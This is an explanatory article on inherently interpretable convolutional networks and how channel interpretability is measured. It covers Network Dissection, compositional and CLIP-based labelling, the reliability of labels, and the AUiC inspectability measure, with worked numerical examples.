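# Inherently interpretable convolutional networks and how their inspectability is measured

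## What it means to inspect a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, most often used for images, that passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which computes new grids of numbers from the previous layer's grids. Training adjusts the weights in these layers until the last layer gives the right answer, which is one label for the whole image in classification or one label per pixel in semantic segmentation. Ordinary training does not require the inner layers to represent anything a person would recognise, and mostly they don't. Designers of inherently interpretable convolutional networks try to change this by constraining the architecture or the training so that each grid in some inner layer stands for one recognisable thing, such as a wheel or a patch of foliage, and few grids are active at once.

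In the ordinary sense, a layer of a convolutional network is inspectable if a person can tell what it represents by looking at its channels. *Semantic Bottlenecks* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) instead measures inspectability by how well each channel in a layer matches a single visual concept. A layer can be inspectable in one sense but not the other.

### From a street photograph to channels

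Take a photograph of a street with a parked car, a tree and a pedestrian. A computer stores it as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window over these grids, say three pixels by three. At every position it multiplies the 27 numbers in the window by 27 weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias and, in many networks, replaces a negative result with zero. The weights and the bias together make up a filter. In the notation of the survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), the value that filter *k* produces at row *i* and column *j* is

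a(i, j, k) = max(0, w(k) · x(i, j) + b(k))

where x(i, j) is the patch of input around that position, w(k) holds the filter's weights and b(k) is its bias. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that gives a large number on one wheel gives a large number on an identical wheel elsewhere in the picture.

An activation map is the grid of values that one filter produces over one image. A layer often has hundreds or thousands of filters, and each produces one channel of the layer's output. Channels are also called "units" or "filter outputs". If a channel responded only to wheels, its activation map for the street photograph would be close to zero except for a patch of high values at each wheel. The next layer takes these maps as its input instead of the colours.

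Each output value adds up contributions from all the input channels. *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example with two input channels and a two-by-two window. The first channel contributes 19 and the second 37, so the output is 56, and nobody can recover the two contributions from the 56 alone.

A 1x1 convolution covers a single location, so it mixes channels without using neighbouring pixels. Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Network In Network* (2013) as a weighted recombination of the incoming maps. For example, if three channels respond to dark surfaces, curved edges and leafy texture, they might read 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on the car's tyre. A 1x1 filter with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 then gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.1. In the crown of the tree, where the same channels read 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9,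 the sum is −0.9, which the ReLU sets to zero. The filter's output is a rough wheel channel, although none of the three input channels detects wheels. The semantic bottlenecks of Losch and colleagues, which are narrow layers inserted into an existing network, consist of 1x1 convolutions.

### Why ordinary channels are hard to read

A network may not have a single channel that detects wheels. Dive into Deep Learning explains that training optimises the channels to be useful jointly, so an edge detector may be a direction in channel space, meaning a fixed weighted sum of several channels, rather than a single channel. A layer has a distributed representation when each concept is spread over many channels and each channel takes part in many concepts.

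In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared how well single channels and combinations of channels mark out concepts in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They used the annotated pictures that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had assembled for *Network Dissection*, a method that labels channels by their overlap with named concepts. For each of 682 concepts with pixel annotations, Fong and Vedaldi found the single channel in a layer that best marked out the concept's pixels, then trained a weighted combination of all the layer's channels to do the same. On held-out images, the combination matched or beat the single channel for 91.6% of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the fifth.

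The size of the gain is more informative than those percentages, because a combination can always put all its weight on one channel and so should lose only when training goes wrong. The authors traced the losses to concepts with very few examples or very small objects. In networks trained with human labels, the combination scored two to four times as high as the best single channel, and in networks trained without them, five to six times as high. When the authors limited how many fifth-layer channels the combination could use, it marked out pixels best with 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. They also found many pictures of a dog or a train in which the best single channel for that concept missed the object altogether. Researchers often illustrate a channel with the images that activate it most strongly, which hides these misses.

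A single channel can also correspond to many concepts. About 15% of first-layer channels were each the best available channel for at least 20 concepts. Some of this sharing is unavoidable, since the paper's figures imply about 64 channels for 682 concepts, an average of nearly 11 concepts per channel. Shared channels can still be easy to interpret. One fifth-layer channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person could reasonably call "torso of a farm animal".

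A polysemantic channel is harder to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe the standard example, a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether some subtle common feature could explain this by generating images that activate the unit as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, side by side.

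Training may produce channels that respond to several unrelated concepts because a layer has too few channels to give each concept its own. In one convolutional network, Olah and colleagues found a fairly clean car detector that responded to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal was spread over several units that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and proposed that it saves space, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place and later layers can still separate the two signals. Fong and Vedaldi had similarly argued that a layer usually has far fewer channels than a complex scene has concepts, so at least some concepts must be represented by combinations of channels. If this explanation is right, a designer who requires each channel to represent a single concept must find the missing capacity elsewhere.

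### Built to be read, or explained afterwards

Researchers can either try to explain a trained network without changing it, using a post-hoc method, or build an inherently interpretable network, whose structure or training is constrained so that what a person reads is part of the computation. Rudin (2018) argued for inherently interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her main objection to post-hoc methods is that a separate explanation model can't be fully faithful, because if it matched the original everywhere, it would be the same model and nobody would need the original.

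That objection applies most strongly to explanations that imitate a network from outside. It applies less strongly to post-hoc methods that describe the network's own channels, because those channels are part of the real computation. However, many channels cannot be described briefly, as the previous pages explained, and this limits these methods.

The most familiar post-hoc explanation is the saliency map, a heat map over the input image that shows which pixels mattered for the output. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog with two heat maps, one for the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. Even a correct heat map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network computes from them.

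A heat map of the network's final answer is even less informative about inner channels, because it has one number per pixel and no entry for any channel. If it highlights a car's wheel, the network may have a wheel channel, a channel for dark discs, or fifty channels that each represent a fraction of "wheel". One can also compute a heat map for a single channel, but it shows only which pixels drive that channel in one picture. The channel's meaning depends on what those pixels have in common with the pixels that drive it in thousands of other pictures, and finding this requires comparing activation maps with a record of what the pictures contain.

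Semantic bottlenecks count as inherently interpretable even though Losch and colleagues start from an already trained network, because they insert and train a new layer, then adapt the layers after it to work from its output. The claim of readability applies to the inserted layer, not to the ordinary layers before it.

### What "sparse" can mean

Interpretable networks are often described as "sparse", which can refer to any of three easily confused properties. Across-channel sparsity means few channels are active at a given image location. Across-image sparsity means a given channel is active in few images or locations. Decision sparsity means few features contribute to a given class's score.

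The table below shows three made-up layers with four channels each, at four locations from four different photographs. A 1 means the channel is active, and a 0 means it is inactive.

| Location | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Car wheel | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Tree | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| Pedestrian | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 |

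In layer A, only one channel is active at each location, which is as sparse across channels as an active layer can be. But it is always the same channel, so it is not sparse across images, and a viewer can't learn from it what is in the picture. In layer B, each channel is inactive at three locations out of four, so each is sparse across images, but all four are active together at the pedestrian. Layer C is sparse both across channels and across images. The average activity rate is the same for all three layers, because each has four active cells out of sixteen.

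Decision sparsity depends on the weights that lead from the channels to a class, which the table doesn't show. Suppose a classifier sits on layer C and scores "city street" by averaging each channel over the photograph and adding the four averages. All four channels enter the score, so the decision is not sparse even though the layer is. A decision can also be sparse when the layer is not, if every channel is active everywhere but the score for "city street" uses only one of them.

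Neuroscientists have observed the first two properties in living tissue. In *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) recorded 674 cells in the visual cortex of monkeys viewing 806 photographs. In the resulting table, the rows (all cells' responses to one image) were sparser than the columns (one cell's responses to all images).

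The case for sparsity rests mostly on human limits. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. This matters most for decision sparsity, where a person has to keep the reasons for one decision in mind. She adds that sparsity helps in some domains and not in others. Sparsity also does not ensure that a channel has a single meaning. A channel that fires at one location in ten thousand, half the time on wheels and half the time on shop signs, is very sparse across images but still polysemantic.

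### Overlap, softmax and entropy

To check whether a channel represents wheels, researchers measure how well its activation map matches the wheels in an image, usually with intersection over union (IoU). An annotator marks the wheel pixels, and a threshold turns the activation map into a binary mask. IoU is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. If the annotator's mask has 12 pixels, the channel's mask has 10, and they share 8, the union is 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 and the IoU is 8/14, or about 0.57.

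IoU penalizes errors on small objects more than the same errors on large ones. Losch and colleagues give the example of a two-pixel annotation where the channel marks one pixel correctly and another wrongly. The intersection is one pixel and the union is three, so the IoU is 1/3. With one missed pixel and one false pixel on a 200-pixel object, the IoU is 199/201, or 0.99. Both this bias and the choice of cut-off matter a good deal when researchers rank layers by their overlap with concepts.

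Two more tools, softmax and entropy, help make channels exclusive. Softmax turns activations into positive shares that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each activation and dividing each result by their total. Activations of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Entropy measures how evenly these shares are spread. It is zero when one channel has everything and highest when all channels have equal shares. Losch and colleagues treat the entropy at an image location as the uncertainty about which channel is active there, and in one version of their method they add it to the loss that training minimizes.

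### Three aims for an inspectable layer

Losch and colleagues aimed to cut the number of channels to a minimum, tie each remaining channel to one semantic concept, and lose as little of the network's performance as possible. They acknowledge that cutting channels is not needed to make a representation less distributed. They do it to make inspection practical, because a person can look through a few dozen activation maps but not thousands.

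The first two aims conflict if channels are polysemantic because the layer has too little room, since a narrower layer has even less. Both can then succeed only if the task needs few concepts, or if the network can do without many of those it had. The third aim helps check whether the layer has discarded something necessary, because that should make the output less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy, but much of her evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of past crimes. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

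Losch and colleagues found no adequate measure of inspectability, so they devised one, the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC). They did not need new measures for the other two properties, since accuracy already had standard measures and channels can be counted.

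## Counting the channels that match named concepts

Before Losch and colleagues proposed the AUiC, researchers mostly measured how readable a layer was by counting the channels that matched a named concept. The standard method is Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017. It runs a large set of annotated pictures through the network without retraining or altering it, records every channel's activation maps, and compares them with the annotations.

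### From annotated pixels to a score

Bau and colleagues assembled the images from five existing collections and named the result Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". It holds over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, which fall into scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but a scene or texture label covers the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". They dropped every label with fewer than ten images. Coverage is uneven, with 491 images for the average object label and 38 for the average scene label.

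Every channel then goes through the same steps. One first finds the value that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all pictures, and uses it as that channel's threshold. Activation maps in deep layers are much coarser than the pictures, so one enlarges each map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the channel's mask. For channel *k* and concept *c*, the score is the IoU over the whole dataset:

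IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|

Here M(k, x) is the mask of channel k in picture x, and L(c, x) is the set of pixels in that picture annotated with concept c. Both sums run over the pictures with at least one label from the concept's category. Because the sums pool many pictures, a channel that responds to cars in one picture and to shop fronts in the next gets a lower score for "car".

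A channel counts as a detector of a concept if its IoU for that concept exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it is labeled only with the one that has the highest IoU. The layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of distinct concepts with at least one detector in the layer.

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, or ten million pixels in all. A channel's mask covers about 0.5% of them, or 50,000 pixels. The annotations might overlap with the mask as follows.

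| Concept | Annotated pixels | Shared with the mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 120,000 | 20,000 | 150,000 | 0.133 |
| Wheel | 10,000 | 6,000 | 54,000 | 0.111 |
| Road | 800,000 | 15,000 | 835,000 | 0.018 |

If "car" and "wheel" both pass for a channel but "car" matches best, the channel gets the label "car". Five channels with that label in the same layer together add one to the layer's score.

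The 0.5% threshold affects which concepts can become a channel's label. Even if the whole mask lay on roads, its IoU with "road" would be only 50,000/800,000, or 0.06. A concept that covers more than an eighth of all pixels could not reach 0.04. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the threshold between 0.25% and 4% in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method. With looser thresholds, more channels got labels for colours and textures. One channel that responded selectively to horses and another that responded to paintings both matched "brown" best once the threshold was loose enough. They chose 0.5% because it brings out such specific responses. A label therefore mainly describes a channel's strongest activations.

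### The counts of 2017

The talk slides *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations* by Zhou, Bau and colleagues give counts for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a small image classifier from 2012, and ResNet, a much deeper one from 2016. The slides cover two versions of each network, one trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, and one trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures of single objects. They label the scene-trained AlexNet's count "object detectors", so the numbers probably exclude textures, parts and the other categories.

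| Network | Trained on | Detectors | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Scenes | 81 | 40 |
| AlexNet | Objects | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet | Scenes | 774 | 84 |
| ResNet | Objects | 858 | 75 |

AlexNet's layer has 256 channels, and about a third of them were detectors in the scene-trained version. ResNet's layer has 2,048 channels, of which 774, or 38%, were detectors. The shares are similar, but ResNet has twice as many unique detectors and averages about nine matching channels for each. The choice of count can also change the ranking, since the ResNet trained on objects has more detectors than the one trained on scenes but fewer unique ones.

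Across all categories, Zhou and colleagues found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they divided this count by the number of channels, VGG ranked first. They preferred the undivided count because it better reflects the variety of concepts in a layer, but acknowledged that it may favour large networks.

The training task also mattered. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects. Bau and colleagues attribute this to scenes being made of many objects, so a network that has to recognise kitchens can use a channel that detects stoves. They also examined networks that learn without human labels, for example by adding colour to grey pictures or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Those networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no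 colour detectors, since its input was grey. Bau and colleagues hypothesise that channels come to represent the concepts that the task requires.

The count varied even when the architecture and task were fixed. Bau and colleagues retrained a scene-classifying AlexNet from three new random starting points and got similar counts each time. They also tried adding batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training and usually speeds training up. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of unique detectors fell sharply. They suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for training to mix channels, but did not test this. Batch normalisation alone doesn't determine the count, because ResNet and DenseNet both use it and still ranked highest.

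Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels produced many more unique detectors but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few more. The initial gain fits the idea that channels share concepts when there are too few of them, but the wide network also lacked the original's fully connected layers, so width was not the only difference.

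Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels with paid raters, who saw 15 highlighted patches per channel and judged whether a phrase described most of them. They compared only channels that people had been able to describe, 194 of the 256 in AlexNet's fifth layer. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for these channels and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Zhou and colleagues broke down the fifth-layer result by category. The automatic labels did worst on textures, where raters accepted 39% of them and 96% of the human descriptions.

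### Rotating a layer

A match between a channel and a concept would mean little if any random mixture of channels matched concepts just as well. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported no difference in meaning between single high-level units and random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating a layer.

A rotation replaces a layer's channels with an equal number of new ones, each a weighted sum of all the old ones, without losing information. Suppose a layer has two channels, one for wheels and one for foliage. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new channels, 0.71 × wheel + 0.71 × foliage and 0.71 × foliage − 0.71 × wheel. At a tyre, where the old channels are 1 and 0, the new ones are 0.71 and −0.71. At a tree, where the old channels are 0 and 1, both new ones are 0.71. The first new channel has the same value in both cases, so it can't be used alone to distinguish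 a tyre from a tree. The two new channels together still distinguish them, and a later layer can recover the original values by rotating back.

Bau and colleagues used the 256 channels of the fifth convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained on scenes. They applied a random rotation of the 256-dimensional space to the layer's output and ran Network Dissection on the new channels. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. When they applied the rotation in small steps from none to full, the count fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on a scene-trained and an object-trained AlexNet. Both networks lost many detectors, and the scene-trained one, which had more to begin with, lost more.

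The rotated network has the same accuracy as the original by construction if the next layer first undoes the rotation. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn from the rotated channels directly. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers, rotated their output and retrained the later layers from scratch. The retrained network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without a rotation.

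Single channels in an ordinary network therefore match named concepts far more often than random directions do. The experiment also shows that two networks can hold the same information and be equally accurate while one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. This is good news for designers of interpretable networks, since a network can be accurate without having unreadable layers.

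However, this comparison is only with random directions. Some other set of directions may match concepts better than the original channels do, and researchers have since looked for such sets by learning a rotation instead of choosing one at random. Random mixtures of 256 channels also still yielded a fifth of the original count of detectors, so a match at the 0.04 level is not strong evidence that training has set a channel aside for a concept.

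### Combinations, formulas and open vocabularies

Network Dissection pairs one channel with one word. Later methods relax one side of that pairing or the other.

Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec, whose AlexNet results were discussed earlier, allows a combination of channels to match a concept. The combinations had to mark a concept's pixels and also detect whether the concept appeared anywhere in a picture. Accuracy on the detection task stopped improving at about 15 channels for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. The IoUs from the pixel task are not comparable with those of Network Dissection, because Net2Vec scored each concept only on pictures that contain it, which hides false alarms in other pictures. Net2Vec shows how a layer encodes a concept such as "dog", but it doesn't show what an individual channel stands for.

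Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still described one channel at a time but allowed descriptions that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One of their channels responds to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The search starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU, extends each by one more concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

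In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the mean IoU of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of that rise is automatic, since raising the length limit only adds options. The formulas are more useful for exposing wrong labels. Network Dissection had labelled one channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but the channel detects sports fields. Its best formula of length ten joins pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several similar places, and reaches an IoU of 0.17.

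Mu and Andreas then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen channels. They judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and 31% a polysemantic channel. In about a third of the meaningful formulas, the words seem unrelated but the pictures share something visible. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" picks out vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. These are their own judgements on one layer of one network, but they suggest that a channel isn't necessarily polysemantic just because its formula lists unrelated words.

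They also found that the network was more often right when its better-explained channels were active, with a correlation of 0.31. In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, because the units whose formulas fit best responded to crude cues such as a single word. A channel that closely matches a named concept may therefore be detecting a shortcut rather than a useful abstraction.

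According to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), beam search may miss the best formula, and checking every formula in the original setting would take about 2.8 × 10^14 operations. The paper proposes a way to find the best one. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that all these labels describe only the highest activations, so they divided each channel's activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each range.

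All of the above depends on pictures that someone has annotated pixel by pixel. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces the annotations with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that can score how well any text fits any picture. The method scores every picture in a set against the 20,000 most common English words and averages the channel's activation map for each picture. It labels the channel with the word whose scores best follow those averages, penalizing words that also fit the layer's other channels. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection.

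Oikarinen and Weng compared the accuracy of CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on the output channels of a scene classifier, where the right label is the name of the class. With both methods choosing from Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the channels correctly and Network Dissection 44%. Even with a picture set that contained no dogs, CLIP-Dissect gave the right breed to 46 of 118 dog-breed channels. Output channels are an easy case, though, because training ties each one to a single class. For 500 randomly chosen channels, people found the label a good match 65.5% of the time.

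Because CLIP-Dissect does without pixel annotations, it ignores where in a picture the channel is active. Wheels and cars mostly appear in the same pictures, so the method has little evidence for choosing between the two words. Oikarinen and Weng name this as its main limitation. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps location information by using a model to draw the concept masks, so users can add a concept without annotating pictures by hand.

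### How reliable the labels are

There are many ways to produce a label, so researchers have started to test the scores they use to judge labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), the most thorough test so far, compared 18 scores.

One example uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A channel responds to the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". If people count how many of the pictures that activate the channel fit a label, they get three for both "pet" and "animal", so this score cannot separate the two. The share of pictures with the concept that activate the channel gives full marks to "dog" and "cat" as well as "pet". Only "pet" has an IoU of 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

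Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. In the first, they removed a channel's correct label from a random half of the pictures that had it, to mimic a description that is too narrow. In the second, they added the label to random pictures until twice as many had it, to mimic a description that is too broad. A sound score should drop in both tests. They ran the tests on vision and language models and on idealised channels, and passed a score if it dropped for more than 90% of channels in every test. The five scores that passed were IoU, the F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. IoU dropped for 94% of real channels in the first test and for over 99% in the second.

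When the label became too broad, the score from asking people about the most strongly activating pictures did not drop for a single channel. This is the most common kind of human check, and Bau and colleagues used it in 2017. Their 71% therefore shows that the labels fit the strongest activations, but it cannot show that the labels are specific enough.

The result supports the use of IoU in Network Dissection, but Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing their tests as necessary, not sufficient. On channels with known meanings, IoU was also worse than correlation at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, probably because reducing activations to "on" or "off" discards information. More importantly, the tests show that IoU can pick the better of two labels for a channel, but not that the best available label is a good one or that 0.04 is the right threshold.

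A label can also depend on which pictures are in the dataset. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this by drawing 100 random resamples of the pictures and relabelling the channels of a ResNet-50 on each. In the examples they show, Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect's labels varied more and included odd abstractions such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that information about location explains the difference, which would mean that the annotations CLIP-Dissect does without are useful.

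They also derived a bound on how far a measured IoU can be from its true value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of examples in which the channel is active, the concept is present, or both. To cover a whole list of concepts at once, one divides δ by the length of the list. For Broden's 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, keeping the error below 0.02 would take about 13,500 such examples. This is a worst case, and typical errors will be smaller. But 0.02 is half of Network Dissection's cut-off, and many Broden concepts appear in a few dozen pictures, so channels just above or below 0.04 could easily change sides with a different dataset.

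In newer labelling methods, a model writes the description. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) found that these descriptions improved when the model was given contrasting pictures as well as those that activate the channel. Two of the paper's three measures use pictures generated from the label. One records how strongly the channel responds to them, and the other how well its response separates them from ordinary photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues had warned about measures of this kind. Pictures generated from "black cat" will activate a channel for cats, so the label looks perfect even though it is too narrow. The third measure, a correlation over real pictures, is less prone to this problem.

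### Missing concepts and weak matches

The method cannot find a concept that is not on the list. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a channel for the corner of a room, which Broden has no label for. A channel for the legs of wooden stools best matches "chair", but it covers so little of each chair that its IoU may stay below 0.04. Either channel could be clear to a person and still add nothing to the count. A channel for a missing concept can also get the name of something nearby and be counted under that false label, as the sports-field channel shows.

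Statistical guarantees don't help here, because Yan and colleagues can construct a set of labels that contains the right one with a known probability only if the right one is among the candidates. A larger vocabulary does help, within the limits of the underlying model. For example, Oikarinen and Weng expect CLIP-Dissect to struggle with specialised material such as astronomical images.

The cut-off of 0.04 is also low. In the example with ten million pixels, a channel counts as a "car" detector when about 6,500 of its 50,000 mask pixels lie on cars, which is 13% of the mask and 5% of all car pixels. This is still about eleven times the IoU of a randomly placed mask, so the match is not due to chance. But the other 87% of the channel's strongest responses are on something else, and the count does not distinguish between the road next to the car and an unrelated object, so a polysemantic channel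 can pass as a detector.

Good examples score higher. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show 30 selected channels for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, with IoUs from 0.06 to 0.29. These scores are far below 1 partly because a mask restricted to the top 0.5% of activations cannot cover a common object. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many detectors each network has but leave the order of the networks the same. This supports using the count to compare networks, but the count doesn't show whether a particular channel can be trusted to indicate a car, because a channel at 0.05 and a channel at 0.29 each add one to it. Losch and colleagues objected to this dependence on fixed cut-offs, among other things, when they designed the AUiC.

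## The area under the inspectability curve

Losch and colleagues set three requirements for a measure of inspectability. It should be a single number, from 0 when no channel matches a concept to 1 when every channel matches one perfectly. It should work for any type of channel, whatever the distribution of its values. It should not favour concepts that cover large areas. They argued that Network Dissection meets none of these requirements. Like Network Dissection, AUiC compares each channel's mask with annotated pixels, but it replaces both of the earlier method's fixed cut-offs.

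### Matching one channel to a concept

Network Dissection uses one threshold per channel for all concepts, while computing AUiC involves searching for a separate threshold for every pair of channel and concept.

At a given threshold, the channel's mask M contains the pixels where the activation exceeds it. L is the set of pixels annotated with the concept, and M′ and L′ are the pixels outside M and outside L. The balanced mIoU is the mean of two overlaps:

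balanced mIoU = ½ × ( Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L| + Σ|M′ ∩ L′| / Σ|M′ ∪ L′| )

The first fraction is the ordinary IoU on the concept, and the second is the IoU on the background. The sums run over every picture in the dataset, including those without the concept, so firing on those lowers a channel's score. Losch and colleagues call this measure "mIoU", but it differs from the usual accuracy measure of the same name for segmentation networks, which averages the IoU over output classes to rate a network's final answers. Balanced mIoU rates one channel against one concept.

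Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pixels, 100 of which show hair. At some threshold, a channel's mask covers 120 pixels, and 60 of them show hair. The union is 100 + 120 − 60 = 160 pixels, so the concept IoU is 60/160, or 0.375. For the background, 9,840 pixels lie outside both the mask and the hair, and 9,940 lie outside at least one of them, so the IoU is 9,840/9,940, or 0.990. The balanced mIoU is the mean of the two IoUs, about 0.682.

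One then varies the threshold and keeps each concept's best result. The channel's label is the concept with the highest balanced mIoU. The table extends the example to three thresholds and a second concept, "person", which covers 600 pixels, including the hair.

| Threshold | Mask pixels | On hair | Balanced mIoU for "hair" | On a person | Balanced mIoU for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 30 | 0.632 | 36 | 0.501 |
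| Middle | 120 | 60 | 0.682 | 100 | 0.554 |
| Low | 400 | 90 | 0.594 | 300 | 0.694 |

The middle threshold is best for "hair" and the low one for "person". The channel gets the label "person" by a small margin, although its strongest activations are mostly on hair. When a channel responds weakly to the area around its preferred concept, lowering the threshold can make a broader concept fit better.

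The background term keeps this search from giving meaningless channels high scores. With plain IoU, a threshold low enough for the mask to cover every pixel gives a score equal to the concept's share of all pixels, so any channel would score at least 0.4 for a concept that covers 40% of the dataset. With balanced mIoU, a mask of every pixel scores 0 on the background, so its mean is half the concept's share. An empty mask scores 0 on the concept, so its mean is half the background's share. Neither can exceed 0.5, and a mask scattered independently of the concept isn't expected to either. For example, if the mask and the concept each cover a random tenth of the pixels, the two IoUs are about 0.05 and 0.82, and their mean is 0.44.

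### From channels to a layer

The score for a layer is based on the best balanced mIoU of each of its K channels, written m(k) here. For any cut-off ξ, one can count the share of channels whose m(k) is at least ξ. Network Dissection does something similar at the single cut-off of 0.04. Losch and colleagues instead plot the share for every cut-off from 0.5 to 1 and take the area under that curve:

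AUiC = (2/K) ∫ Σ 1[m(k) ≥ ξ] dξ, with ξ running from 0.5 to 1

The bracket is 1 if the channel passes the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't. The interval has length one half, so the factor 2 scales the result to the range from 0 to 1. AUiC differs from the AUC used in statistics, which is the area under a curve of hits against false alarms.

For example, a layer might have four channels whose best scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Three quarters of the channels pass cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.6, half pass those between 0.6 and 0.7, and a quarter pass those between 0.7 and 0.9. The area is 0.075 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.175, and doubling it gives an AUiC of 0.35.

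The formula has a simpler equivalent, which Losch and colleagues do not give. One can integrate each channel's bracket separately and add up afterwards. A channel with a score above 0.5 passes all cut-offs from 0.5 up to m(k), so its integral is m(k) − 0.5, and doubling this gives 2m(k) − 1. Since 2m(k) is the sum of the two IoUs,

AUiC = average over channels of max(0, concept IoU + background IoU − 1)

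The four channels above contribute 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the average is again 0.35. The channel in the first example, treated as a hair channel, would contribute 0.375 + 0.990 − 1, or about 0.365.

Written this way, the formula shows that the balancing mainly removes the unearned advantage of large concepts and doesn't protect small ones, so AUiC corrects less of the size bias than the word "balanced" suggests. When a concept is small, almost everything is background and the background IoU is close to 1. The contribution is then close to the plain concept IoU, with the same penalty for small errors. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pixels, and a channel misses one pixel of a two-pixel object and marks one pixel outside it. Its plain IoU is 1/3 and its balanced mIoU is 0.67, but it contributes only 0.33 to AUiC. With the same two errors on a 200-pixel object, the contribution is still 0.99.

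### How much depends on the threshold

AUiC rates each channel at its best threshold, but a person who looks at an activation map sees all its values at once. Losch and colleagues therefore added a second number, the stability S. For each channel, they keep the concept already chosen, compute the balanced mIoU at every threshold, and take the area under the resulting curve, Λ(k). They then put Λ(k) in place of m(k) in the AUiC formula and divide the result by the AUiC. After the same rearrangement as before,

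S = Σ max(0, 2Λ(k) − 1) / Σ max(0, 2m(k) − 1)

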